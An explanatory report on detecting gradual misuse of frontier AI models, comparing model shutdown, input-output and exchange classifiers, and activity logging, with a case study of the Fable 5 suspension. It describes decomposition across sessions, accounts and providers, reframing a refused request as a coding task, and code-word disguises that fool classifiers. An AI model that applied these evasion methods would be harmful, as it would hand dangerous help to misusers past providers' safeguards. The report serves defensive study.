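# Detecting gradual misuse of frontier models: shutdown, input-output classifiers and activity logging compared

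## What is gradual misuse, and why is it hard to see?

Gradual misuse is trying to get dangerous help from an artificial intelligence (AI) model in small, harmless-looking steps spread over time, conversations or accounts. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable of their day, which companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run on their own computers and offer through websites and programming interfaces. These companies forbid uses such as weapons development, malware and fraud, and they train their models to refuse openly harmful requests. Gradual misuse avoids these refusals because none of its requests has to be openly harmful. Researchers use the term decomposition for splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. A campaign is all the requests that serve one harmful goal, whoever sends them.

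Providers can counter a campaign in three broad ways. They can withdraw the model from all users, which is called model-level shutdown. They can run classifiers, automated systems that judge requests and answers as they pass. Or they can keep an activity log, a record of requests, answers and account data, and search it later for connections.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes an attacker who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not asked directly how to build a bomb. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's own account of operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who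 used Claude, Anthropic's model, to look up suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents. Anthropic called the requests "individually mundane", but together they amounted to a scheme for getting restricted goods to Russia past European trade controls, probably for government and defence customers.

Knowing the user's intent would settle most such cases, but people rarely state it. Research on a new vaccine can look much like work on a biological weapon, and Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told The New York Times that nobody announces a plan to kill everybody like a comic-book villain, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Similarly, computer security professionals break into systems every day with the owner's permission. Their work differs from a crime in who does it and under what authority,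 as Anthropic explained when describing the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model. A single request seldom contains that information.

Gradual misuse can also happen without any plan to hide it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is based on the expectation that non-experts would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. The provider receives a project of that length in pieces, whether or not anyone meant to disguise it. The company acknowledged that a short exchange might also help a great deal, but judged this less likely and left such cases out of its main analysis.

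### Four patterns

A session is one continuous conversation or one run of an agent, which is a model that carries out a task with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Each session has its own context, the text the model works from. An exchange is a user's request and the model's answer, read in the context of their conversation. Campaigns differ in how far apart their exchanges are, and that distance determines which records a defender would have to join.

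| Pattern | How the requests arrive | What a defender must put together |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation inside one session | They begin innocently and move by degrees towards the goal | One conversation, from start to finish |
| Spread over one account's sessions | Each part goes to a fresh session | The history of that account |
| Spread over several accounts | Separate accounts ask for separate parts | The histories of accounts with no open link between them |
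| Spread over several providers | Parts go to models from different companies, or to a model on the user's own machine | Records that no single company holds |

Escalation leaves all the evidence in one place. It also tends to fail. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that the attacker is still trying to get an openly harmful answer, which a filter on the model's output can stop.

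A fresh session removes that advantage. Isak and Dressman (2026) point out in *Magnet* that the agent starts each session with an empty context, while the person behind it keeps everything from the last one. One of their test cases was a phishing kit (a fake login page with the email that lures people to it), and each part had an ordinary office purpose when requested. On average, requesting the parts over several sessions succeeded twice as often as requesting them in a single prompt. In a real case, Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that developed guidance software for rockets and missiles and divided the work among sessions so that none revealed the whole. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

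When misuse is spread across several accounts, the defender first has to discover that the accounts belong together. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) studied an automated form of this, in which one program coordinates the overall goal and assigns narrow tasks to agents under different accounts. A monitor that judges one context at a time never receives the evidence it needs, however good its judgement. Even after linking the accounts, the defender still has to work out which ones were misused. Anthropic traced nine accounts to a team in Russia that was building software for a drone swarm, and eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

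Misuse is most widely spread when it involves several providers. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can obtain harmful results from a combination of models even when each model is safe on its own. One user in China, whom Anthropic banned, used Claude to develop targeting software that he had connected to a model on an internal network, where no outside company could observe it. In such cases a provider can do little beyond telling others what it has found. Anthropic says it shared its findings with other companies when actors had also worked on their platforms.

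Real campaigns mix these patterns, and one that begins as a single long conversation may move to a second account after a ban.

### How harmless answers add up

Glukhov and his co-authors gave the problem a formal shape. Most safety tests ask whether a model produced a forbidden output. The score is one if it did and zero if it did not, and a safe model is one that always scores zero. Glukhov and colleagues instead ask how much closer the answers have brought someone to the solution of a forbidden question. They start from the probability that the person assigns to the correct solution before talking to the model, and compare it with the probability afterwards:

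leakage = p(after) × log [ p(after) / p(before) ]

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the person has become. The factor in front gives more weight to increases that end in high confidence. Without it, a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 would count as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, although only the second leaves the person nearly sure.

In a village raffle, for example, the tickets run from 000 to 999, and the organiser has promised not to reveal the winning number before the evening. A villager considers all 1,000 numbers equally likely, so p(before) is 0.001. He asks four people one small question each, and they all answer truthfully. The table gives the leakage in bits (base-2 logarithms).

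| Answer | Numbers left, from this answer alone | Leakage alone | Numbers left, from all answers so far | Leakage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last digit is 7 | 100 | 0.033 | 100 | 0.033 |
| The first digit is even | 500 | 0.002 | 50 | 0.086 |
| The middle digit is 8 or 9 | 200 | 0.012 | 10 | 0.66 |
| The first digit is below 4 | 400 | 0.003 | 4 | 1.99 |

The answers leak 0.05 bits in total when taken one by one, but 1.99 bits, about forty times as much, when taken together. The villager has four candidates left: 087, 097, 287 and 297. If a fifth person tells him that the digits add up to 15, only 087 remains and the leakage jumps to 9.97 bits. That fifth answer on its own would have left 73 candidates.

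A rule against naming the winning ticket would allow all five replies. It scores each reply zero, so their total is also zero. A stricter rule that blocks any reply revealing more than, say, a tenth of a bit of information to a person who knows nothing yet would also allow all five. To stop the villager, somebody would have to know what he had already heard.

Glukhov and colleagues compare this with the history of data privacy. Organisations once believed they could publish records safely if they removed the names. Researchers then identified individuals by matching combinations of the remaining details with information from other sources, and the field turned to methods that limit how much a release can reveal about any one person.

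The same remedy makes AI models less useful to honest users. The paper describes a mechanism that caps leakage by sometimes returning a blank instead of the answer, more often where the worst possible leakage is higher. If an answer could leak ten times the permitted amount, all users receive it one time in ten, so honest users keep a tenth of its value. The paper also proves that any mechanism of this kind restricts what an honest user can learn, to the extent that it overlaps with what a malicious user wants to know.

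The formula is of little direct use as a detector, because a provider does not know which forbidden question a user has in mind, or whether there is one, and cannot look up what the user believed beforehand. Glukhov and his co-authors could calculate leakage because they used multiple-choice questions and had a second language model play the malicious user, so they could read off the probability it gave each option before and after seeing the answers. The definition does establish that a detector of gradual misuse would have to approximate a quantity that depends on the person and the series of answers, and that no single answer contains.

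### Where the safeguards act

Suppose a user asks a model hosted on the provider's computers to write a short email telling staff that their passwords expire on Friday. IT departments often send such emails, and so do criminals trying to steal passwords.

The request arrives with an account's credentials, and the provider can reject it immediately if it has banned that account. An input classifier may then check the request before the model answers. The model, whose training is a further safeguard, writes the email or refuses. As the text appears, an output classifier may check it and cut it off. An exchange classifier does the same but also considers the request and the conversation. In this case there is no good reason to block the email at any of these stages, and the user has it within seconds.

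If the provider stores the exchange, slower systems can examine it later. Anthropic notes that these offline classifiers can outperform live ones because no user is waiting and they can use more computing power. An investigator might find that the same account had requested a copy of a company's login page the week before. The provider can then ban the account or adjust its classifiers. Anthropic estimates that this often takes one to ten days, while a new kind of defence takes weeks to months. But some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither requests nor answers after processing, so an investigator would have no stored record linking the email to the earlier request.

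Model-level shutdown acts at the point where the model would have run. The request finds no model there, and neither does anybody else's.

Preventing misuse means keeping harmful help from reaching the user, detecting it means recognising that somebody is seeking such help, and responding means acting on that knowledge. Shutdown is a response. People at the company or in government must first learn of a danger, and shutting the model down does not identify any misusers. Classifiers detect and block in one step, so they can prevent harm that is visible within a single exchange. A log only makes detection possible, because somebody has to analyse it or feed it to a stateful monitor, a detector that keeps evidence from earlier requests and uses it to judge new ones.

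All of this applies only where the safeguards run. Anthropic introduced classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on a report by the company, the classifiers did not run on traffic from contractors who rated and tested its models until April 2026. Some 50,000 people had contractor access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the company could neither stop a harmful exchange at the time nor look for one in a log later.

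Prevention is also a matter of degree. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer might argue that its product is safe enough, treats safeguards as barriers that slow a misuser down. Testers try to get a representative set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer plots the number of successes against hours worked. The developer then adjusts the curves for measures it assesses separately, such as account bans. By this measure, a ban that interrupts a campaign for a week has some value even if the person comes back.

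### Counting catches and false alarms

Recall and the false positive rate describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. If a provider's traffic contains 20 harmful campaigns and 10,000 harmless sessions, a detector that catches 15 of the campaigns and flags 100 of the harmless sessions has a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 1%.

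Recall for gradual misuse depends on whether campaigns or individual requests are counted. If each of the 20 campaigns consists of ten requests, and the detector flagged just one request in each of the 15 campaigns it caught, recall is 75% by campaign but 7.5% by request (15 out of 200). In their 2026 study of distributed attacks, Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught once the monitor denies one of its harmful requests. That is sensible if one alarm leads to an investigation of everything connected with it, but generous if the only result is one refused request. They also record how many steps the attacker had taken by then, since an alarm at the tenth request of ten comes too late to prevent much.

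Providers can let fewer dangerous requests through by refusing more legitimate ones. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than its earlier models, so the classifiers also block requests that are probably fine but do not look clearly safe. A wider margin does less against decomposition, which splits a harmful task into requests that are each meant to look clearly safe.

### Does splitting a task take an expert?

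A serious objection to treating gradual misuse as a major danger is that a person who asks for something in parts has to know what the parts are and whether the answers fit together. Someone who knows that much may need little help from a model.

Some of the evidence supports this. An expert produced the decompositions that Isak and Dressman tested, and for some of the nine models, notably Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, splitting the task did not meaningfully raise the success rate. The groups that Anthropic caught writing weapons software already had expertise in the hardware and access to it.

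Other results suggest that a second model can supply the skill of dividing a problem even when it can't solve the problem itself. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues measured uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, as the success rate with a strong, guarded model minus the rate with a weak, unguarded one. The weak model wrote the sub-questions, and it wrote better ones after being trained to do so, although it still lacked the knowledge to answer the original questions. In their later study with agents, a coordinator that could solve none of a set of hard security exercises on its own solved more than a third of them by directing stronger models.

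Field data on computer crime point the same way. Anthropic reviewed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that the dangerous users stood out for orchestration, the ability to organise models into a working operation, and no longer for technical skill. The sample contains only people the company caught, so it misses anybody who split a task well enough to escape notice.

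These findings come mostly from tasks where a computer can check the result. Multiple-choice questions have a correct option, and the coordinator in the security exercises had a tool that reported whether it had succeeded. Physical projects have no such check, and a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer until something fails. The objection is therefore probably weakest for hacking and fraud and strongest for weapons that must be built and tested, though no experiment described here compared novices with experts on a long physical project. The Yemeni group did test-fire a rocket. According to Anthropic, the test appears to have failed, and the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

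## What does shutting down a model achieve against gradual misuse?

Shutting down a model stops every misuse campaign that depends on it, along with all legitimate use. A provider can do this without knowing which users are misusing the model, or whether any are. Narrower responses affect fewer people, but most require more information about those people.

| Response | What somebody must know first | Who loses something |
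|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | That this exchange looks harmful | One user, who loses one answer |
| Ending a session | That the conversation as a whole is moving towards harm | One user, who can start a new session |
| Banning an account | That the account's history, or outside information about its owner, points to misuse | Everyone who uses the account |
| Disabling a feature | That the misuse depends on a particular feature, such as running code | Everyone who uses the feature |
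| Restricting the model to vetted users | That the model is too dangerous for general release, and who the applicants are | Everyone who has not passed the vetting |
| Withdrawing the model | That the model is too dangerous to run at all for now | Everyone |

Refusals, ended sessions and bans depend on evidence of a user's behaviour, and a slow campaign reveals little in any one exchange. Sometimes the evidence comes from outside the developer. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had cut off a telecommunications firm's access to Mythos, a restricted model, after a request from the US government. Officials reportedly suspected the firm of ties to China.

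Providers disable features, vet users or withdraw a model on the basis of evidence about the model, such as a test in which its safeguards failed. Gathering that evidence doesn't require examining customers' requests, so withdrawal by itself doesn't detect misuse. Withdrawal also prevents new exchanges in which the provider might have noticed a campaign. The provider can still search any records it stored before the shutdown, but it could have done that with the model running.

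### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that blocked dangerous cybersecurity work. The classifiers had a wide safety margin, so they also blocked a good deal of harmless work.

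Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a way around these safeguards. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an account by Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who appears to be the only outside expert to have read the researchers' report. The researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but did the work when the researchers presented it as an ordinary coding task. The researchers then turned the output by hand, in several steps, into scripts for testing the repairs.

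Amazon notified Anthropic of the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it with White House officials and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, the subject came up in a call about something else. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays reporting by Politico, says Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

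On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or remove the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Its main demand, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, was that Anthropic apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving access to any "foreign person", wherever that person was.

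Nationality mattered because US export law also applies inside the country. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, according to the law firm Steptoe. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve Canadians in Chicago as well as those in Toronto, and the rule also covered its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

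Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary, so the government's reasons come mostly from officials who spoke anonymously. They believed the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that they also felt Amazon's findings gave them "proof" of a national security concern. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* says officials first sought a voluntary takedown during a day of discussions, and quotes one who called export controls "a last resort". A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had received no earlier warning.

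Officials had also lost trust in the company. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government oversight of new models. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports officials' complaint that Anthropic released Fable 5 without waiting for the clearinghouse that could have reviewed it. The National Security Agency had pushed for emergency export controls before the release, while Anthropic was giving more organisations access to Mythos. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the administration.

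Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. It added that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry, since no provider can prevent them all.

Anthropic later reported that less capable models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and was a party to the dispute. More than 100 security experts and technology executives made a similar argument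 in an open letter, and Moussouris, who had read the report, thought it should never have led to export controls.

The officials also had a point, because a safeguard had failed, although the available evidence suggests that an attacker would have gained nothing new from the failure. Anthropic lists exploit development among the uses that Fable 5 should block. Its statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known vulnerabilities, and the exploit code came up in the later post. thezvi, however, denies that there was any jailbreak.

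On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026), and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first, for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline, with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often than before.

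In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards for future releases and to tell it about any malicious activity. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports these terms from a second Lutnick letter, which Reuters saw.

A reported jailbreak led to the order. The technique came from researchers testing the model, and neither the officials nor Anthropic described detecting a misuse campaign. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, while Anthropic expects a non-expert's weapons project to take weeks or months. If someone had already begun a slow campaign using the model, the shutdown interrupted it by accident.

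### How severe is a jailbreak?

One reason for the confusion in June was that companies and governments had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
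- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4 on Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level afterwards but not lower it. If a finding scores zero for capability gain, the process ends and the finding stays at level 0, "informational".

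Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today gives them nothing and scores zero, because every scanner already detects it. If Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique are right, the Amazon finding would presumably also score at or near the bottom.

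The draft grades techniques for getting past safeguards, so a campaign whose requests all pass the safeguards without a jailbreak would get no score. One example is the scheme of the Moscow procurement manager who used Claude to look up suppliers and request quotes. His scheme also falls outside cybersecurity, the only field the draft covers.

One could argue that splitting a task is itself a technique. Its score then depends on whether the assessor scores each answer separately or all of them together. Suppose that fifty permitted answers add up to an attack tool better than any on the market. The draft measures capability gain by what a single successful jailbreak adds. If each answer contains only what a textbook or another model could supply, each scores zero and the assessor doesn't go on to the other criteria. Scored together, the fifty answers might earn the top score for capability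 gain. Breadth and discoverability could also be high, because people can split many kinds of task and researchers have published the idea. Ease of weaponisation would stay low as long as somebody had to plan the parts and assemble them by hand.

The draft lets assessors raise a level when a jailbreak combines with other open findings into something materially worse. That provision covers combinations of reported flaws, but not the permitted answers a user has already collected.

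Those earlier answers can make a minor jailbreak more useful than its score suggests. Someone who has obtained nine parts of a project through permitted requests needs a jailbreak only for the tenth. A jailbreak that works for one narrow task scores low for breadth, but it could be enough to finish the project. The assessor would need the user's history to recognise this, and none of the four criteria includes it.

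### Who can order a withdrawal?

A provider can take its own model offline, subject to its contracts, but a government needs a legal basis. In June the US government relied on two. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

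Mayer Brown considers this use of the law novel. The department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

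The order was also hard to reconcile with the administration's own policy. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) points out that the executive order of 2 June had explicitly ruled out mandatory government licensing of models. Ten days later, Anthropic needed a licence. Nobody had ordered Anthropic to shut down access for Americans, but it did so because it could not apply a rule about foreign access user by user.

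Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to request, where necessary and appropriate, that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also make milder requests under the same article. It can ask the provider to comply with its legal duties, or to reduce risk if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the Union. It may open a dialogue with the provider first, and it can make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that fails to comply with a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the 2024 text, the Commission can impose these fines from 2 August 2026.

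For AI systems, the Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, from recall, which takes back or disables a product that people already have. Anthropic's action on 12 June was closer to a recall. A request under Article 93 does not require a jailbreak. Evidence that several campaigns had used the same model could in principle support one, but someone would have to detect the campaigns first.

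California nearly adopted a different rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed the means to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", defined as stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. The definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded and controlled. Developers would also have had to state in advance the conditions for using the shutdown and consider that it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

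Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anybody used them in high-risk settings. California's later frontier-model law, SB 53 of 2025, has no full-shutdown clause.

Some critics of the June order want the government to have this kind of power. Anthropic said the state should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set by statute. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took a similar position in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. He would reserve the power for extraordinary situations and keep it free of "impulse and political favoritism".

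### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

Shutting down a model deprives a future campaign of, at most, the difference in capability between that model and the best substitute the misuser can get. If Anthropic's tests are right, there was no difference for the work in Amazon's report. The difference could be large for work at the limit of what any model can do. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

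Splitting a task into parts tends to narrow the difference between a stronger model and a weaker one, because the parts are often easier than the whole and the weaker model can handle many of them. The misuser may also have a model on his own computer. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. The security experts who wrote to Lutnick estimated that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American models.

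Shutting down a model does not take back what it has already revealed, so how much a misuse campaign loses depends on when the shutdown happens. A campaign that has just begun may have to start again with a less capable model, while one that is missing only a single piece of information may find it elsewhere.

Shutting down a model cuts off lawful users at once. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and after the suspension Steptoe advised firms not to let anything critical depend on a single model. The loss was greater for people using the models to protect software. Companies with early access to Mythos had been looking for vulnerabilities in their own systems before attackers could find them. Any flaws they had not fixed remained open to an attacker with a different model.

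These drawbacks may be acceptable when a flaw is broad and nobody has a narrower fix. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak for a model with dangerous abilities, the classifiers no longer stop the requests. Bans come only after an investigation, and a new kind of defence takes longer. Even the classifier for the narrow technique in Amazon's report entered public use only 19 days after the order. In the meantime, a provider has to accept the danger, limit who can use the model or take it offline.

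Anthropic thinks someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. For the most severe class, it promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it has not said whether these include withdrawing the model. thezvi, a harsh critic of the June order, accepts that the White House should be able to have a model taken down in a claimed emergency and should receive some deference, with the actual claims examined afterwards.

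With gradual misuse, a provider might also consider a shutdown when the model has no known flaw. For example, it might learn from an intelligence service that somebody is using its model to develop a weapon, but be unable to find the accounts it would need to ban. It could then withdraw the model while investigators search the log. This would be hard to justify for an ordinary fraud, but easier to defend if the weapon could kill thousands of people and the other available models are clearly worse. The June case was nothing like this, and the argument remains hypothetical.

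Restricting the model to vetted users will often bring much of the benefit of a shutdown with less disruption. Mythos 5 returned this way on 26 June, four days before the controls ended. The provider has fewer accounts to watch and knows who is behind them. However, someone has to choose the users, and this can be contentious. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had nothing against extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", The Straits Times reports. Vetting also does not rule out gradual misuse, because an employee of an approved organisation can still split a harmful task into smaller requests.

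## How do input and output classifiers work, and what do they miss?

Classifiers let a provider block individual requests and answers while keeping a model available to everybody. They are AI models, usually much smaller than the one they monitor, and each only checks whether a text belongs to a forbidden class of content. They work within seconds and don't require the provider to already suspect the user, but they can only check the text they receive.

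### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the method that the company still uses. The method starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language principles defining what the model may and may not produce. For example, the list might permit recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. Claude then writes large numbers of sample requests and answers for every permitted and forbidden class. The developers translate some of these and rewrite others in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless queries from a contractor to reduce false alarms. Each example has a label, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores agree with the labels.

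The training examples come from the rules, so developers can respond to a new kind of attack or to user complaints by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining the classifier.

The finished classifier produces a score, and the provider has to choose the threshold above which a score triggers a flag. In later experiments, Anthropic ran its classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and set the threshold so that they refused one request in a thousand.

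An input classifier scores a complete request, while an output classifier scores an answer as it is being written, which is harder because the text is unfinished. The output classifier updates its score as the answer grows and stops the answer the first time the score crosses a threshold. For example, an answer about household chemicals might score low during three opening sentences of safety advice, then score high when it turns to producing a toxic gas, so the user would receive only those three sentences.

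Anthropic tested a prototype of its classifiers by offering outsiders up to $15,000 to break it. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one technique that would make the guarded model answer ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The company then tested a revised version with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, and the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The revised version increased computation by 23.7%. It also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

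In February 2025 Anthropic opened the system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four entrants got answers to all eight, one of them using what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

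### Why judging requests and answers separately failed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past this pair of classifiers. In the first, the attacker scatters a forbidden request through a long, harmless-looking text and has the model put it together. The input classifier does not flag the fragments. In the second, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The output classifier misses this because it checks the answer without the request that explains the code.

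Such attacks also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. This did little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the gap between the two attacks suggested that somebody could find a third that weakens the model even less.

Their remedy was the exchange classifier, which first scores the request alone, then keeps scoring the growing answer together with the conversation that led to it. This needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well when given the answer too. But it needed more computing power because a larger model now had to check every answer.

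To compare the systems, Anthropic again paid people to attack them. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had to find one strategy that worked on all of them. Other language models graded the answers against those of an unguarded model. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a technique that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers.

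| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

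With counts this small, chance could easily explain why 226,000 attempts revealed two vulnerabilities rather than the roughly four expected at the oldest system's rate. Chance is a less likely explanation for the three newer systems' combined total of eight, compared with about 19 expected at that rate. The comparison is still rough because the systems protected different models and the researchers replaced half of the questions partway through.

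### Cascades and probes

A cascade saves money by running an expensive classifier only on traffic that a cheaper one has flagged. In the two-stage system, a small classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a classifier roughly three times its size. The first stage escalates requests instead of refusing them, so the developers could let it raise many false alarms without disrupting users. But because it had to check every exchange, it still accounted for about 77% of the system's cost.

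The final version replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which reuses work the guarded model has already done. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

score at token t = w · a(t) + b

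Here a(t) is the list of activations at that token, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A standard function turns the score into a probability of harm. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, based on Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

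Two changes in training made the probe much more accurate. The first was to average its scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word could not raise an alarm. The second was to give the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. Cunningham and colleagues did this because the labels apply to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score each token. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe to rate that shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. With the new weighting, the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless without being penalized, but is penalized heavily for a confident false alarm. This works for a conversation that later turns openly harmful, but if a project never does, its scores can stay low throughout.

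In the final system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combined the two scores, weighting the probe's by 0.55 and the classifier's by 0.45. A score of zero means that harm is as likely as not. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the system would let the answer continue. The combination did better than either part alone, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes.

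The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no technique that drew out answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computation if it guarded Claude Opus 4. In a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, to 0.05% from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured on real traffic with their own version of the older system. The article claims an 87% drop because it starts from the 0.38% reported in the 2025 study. The final system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

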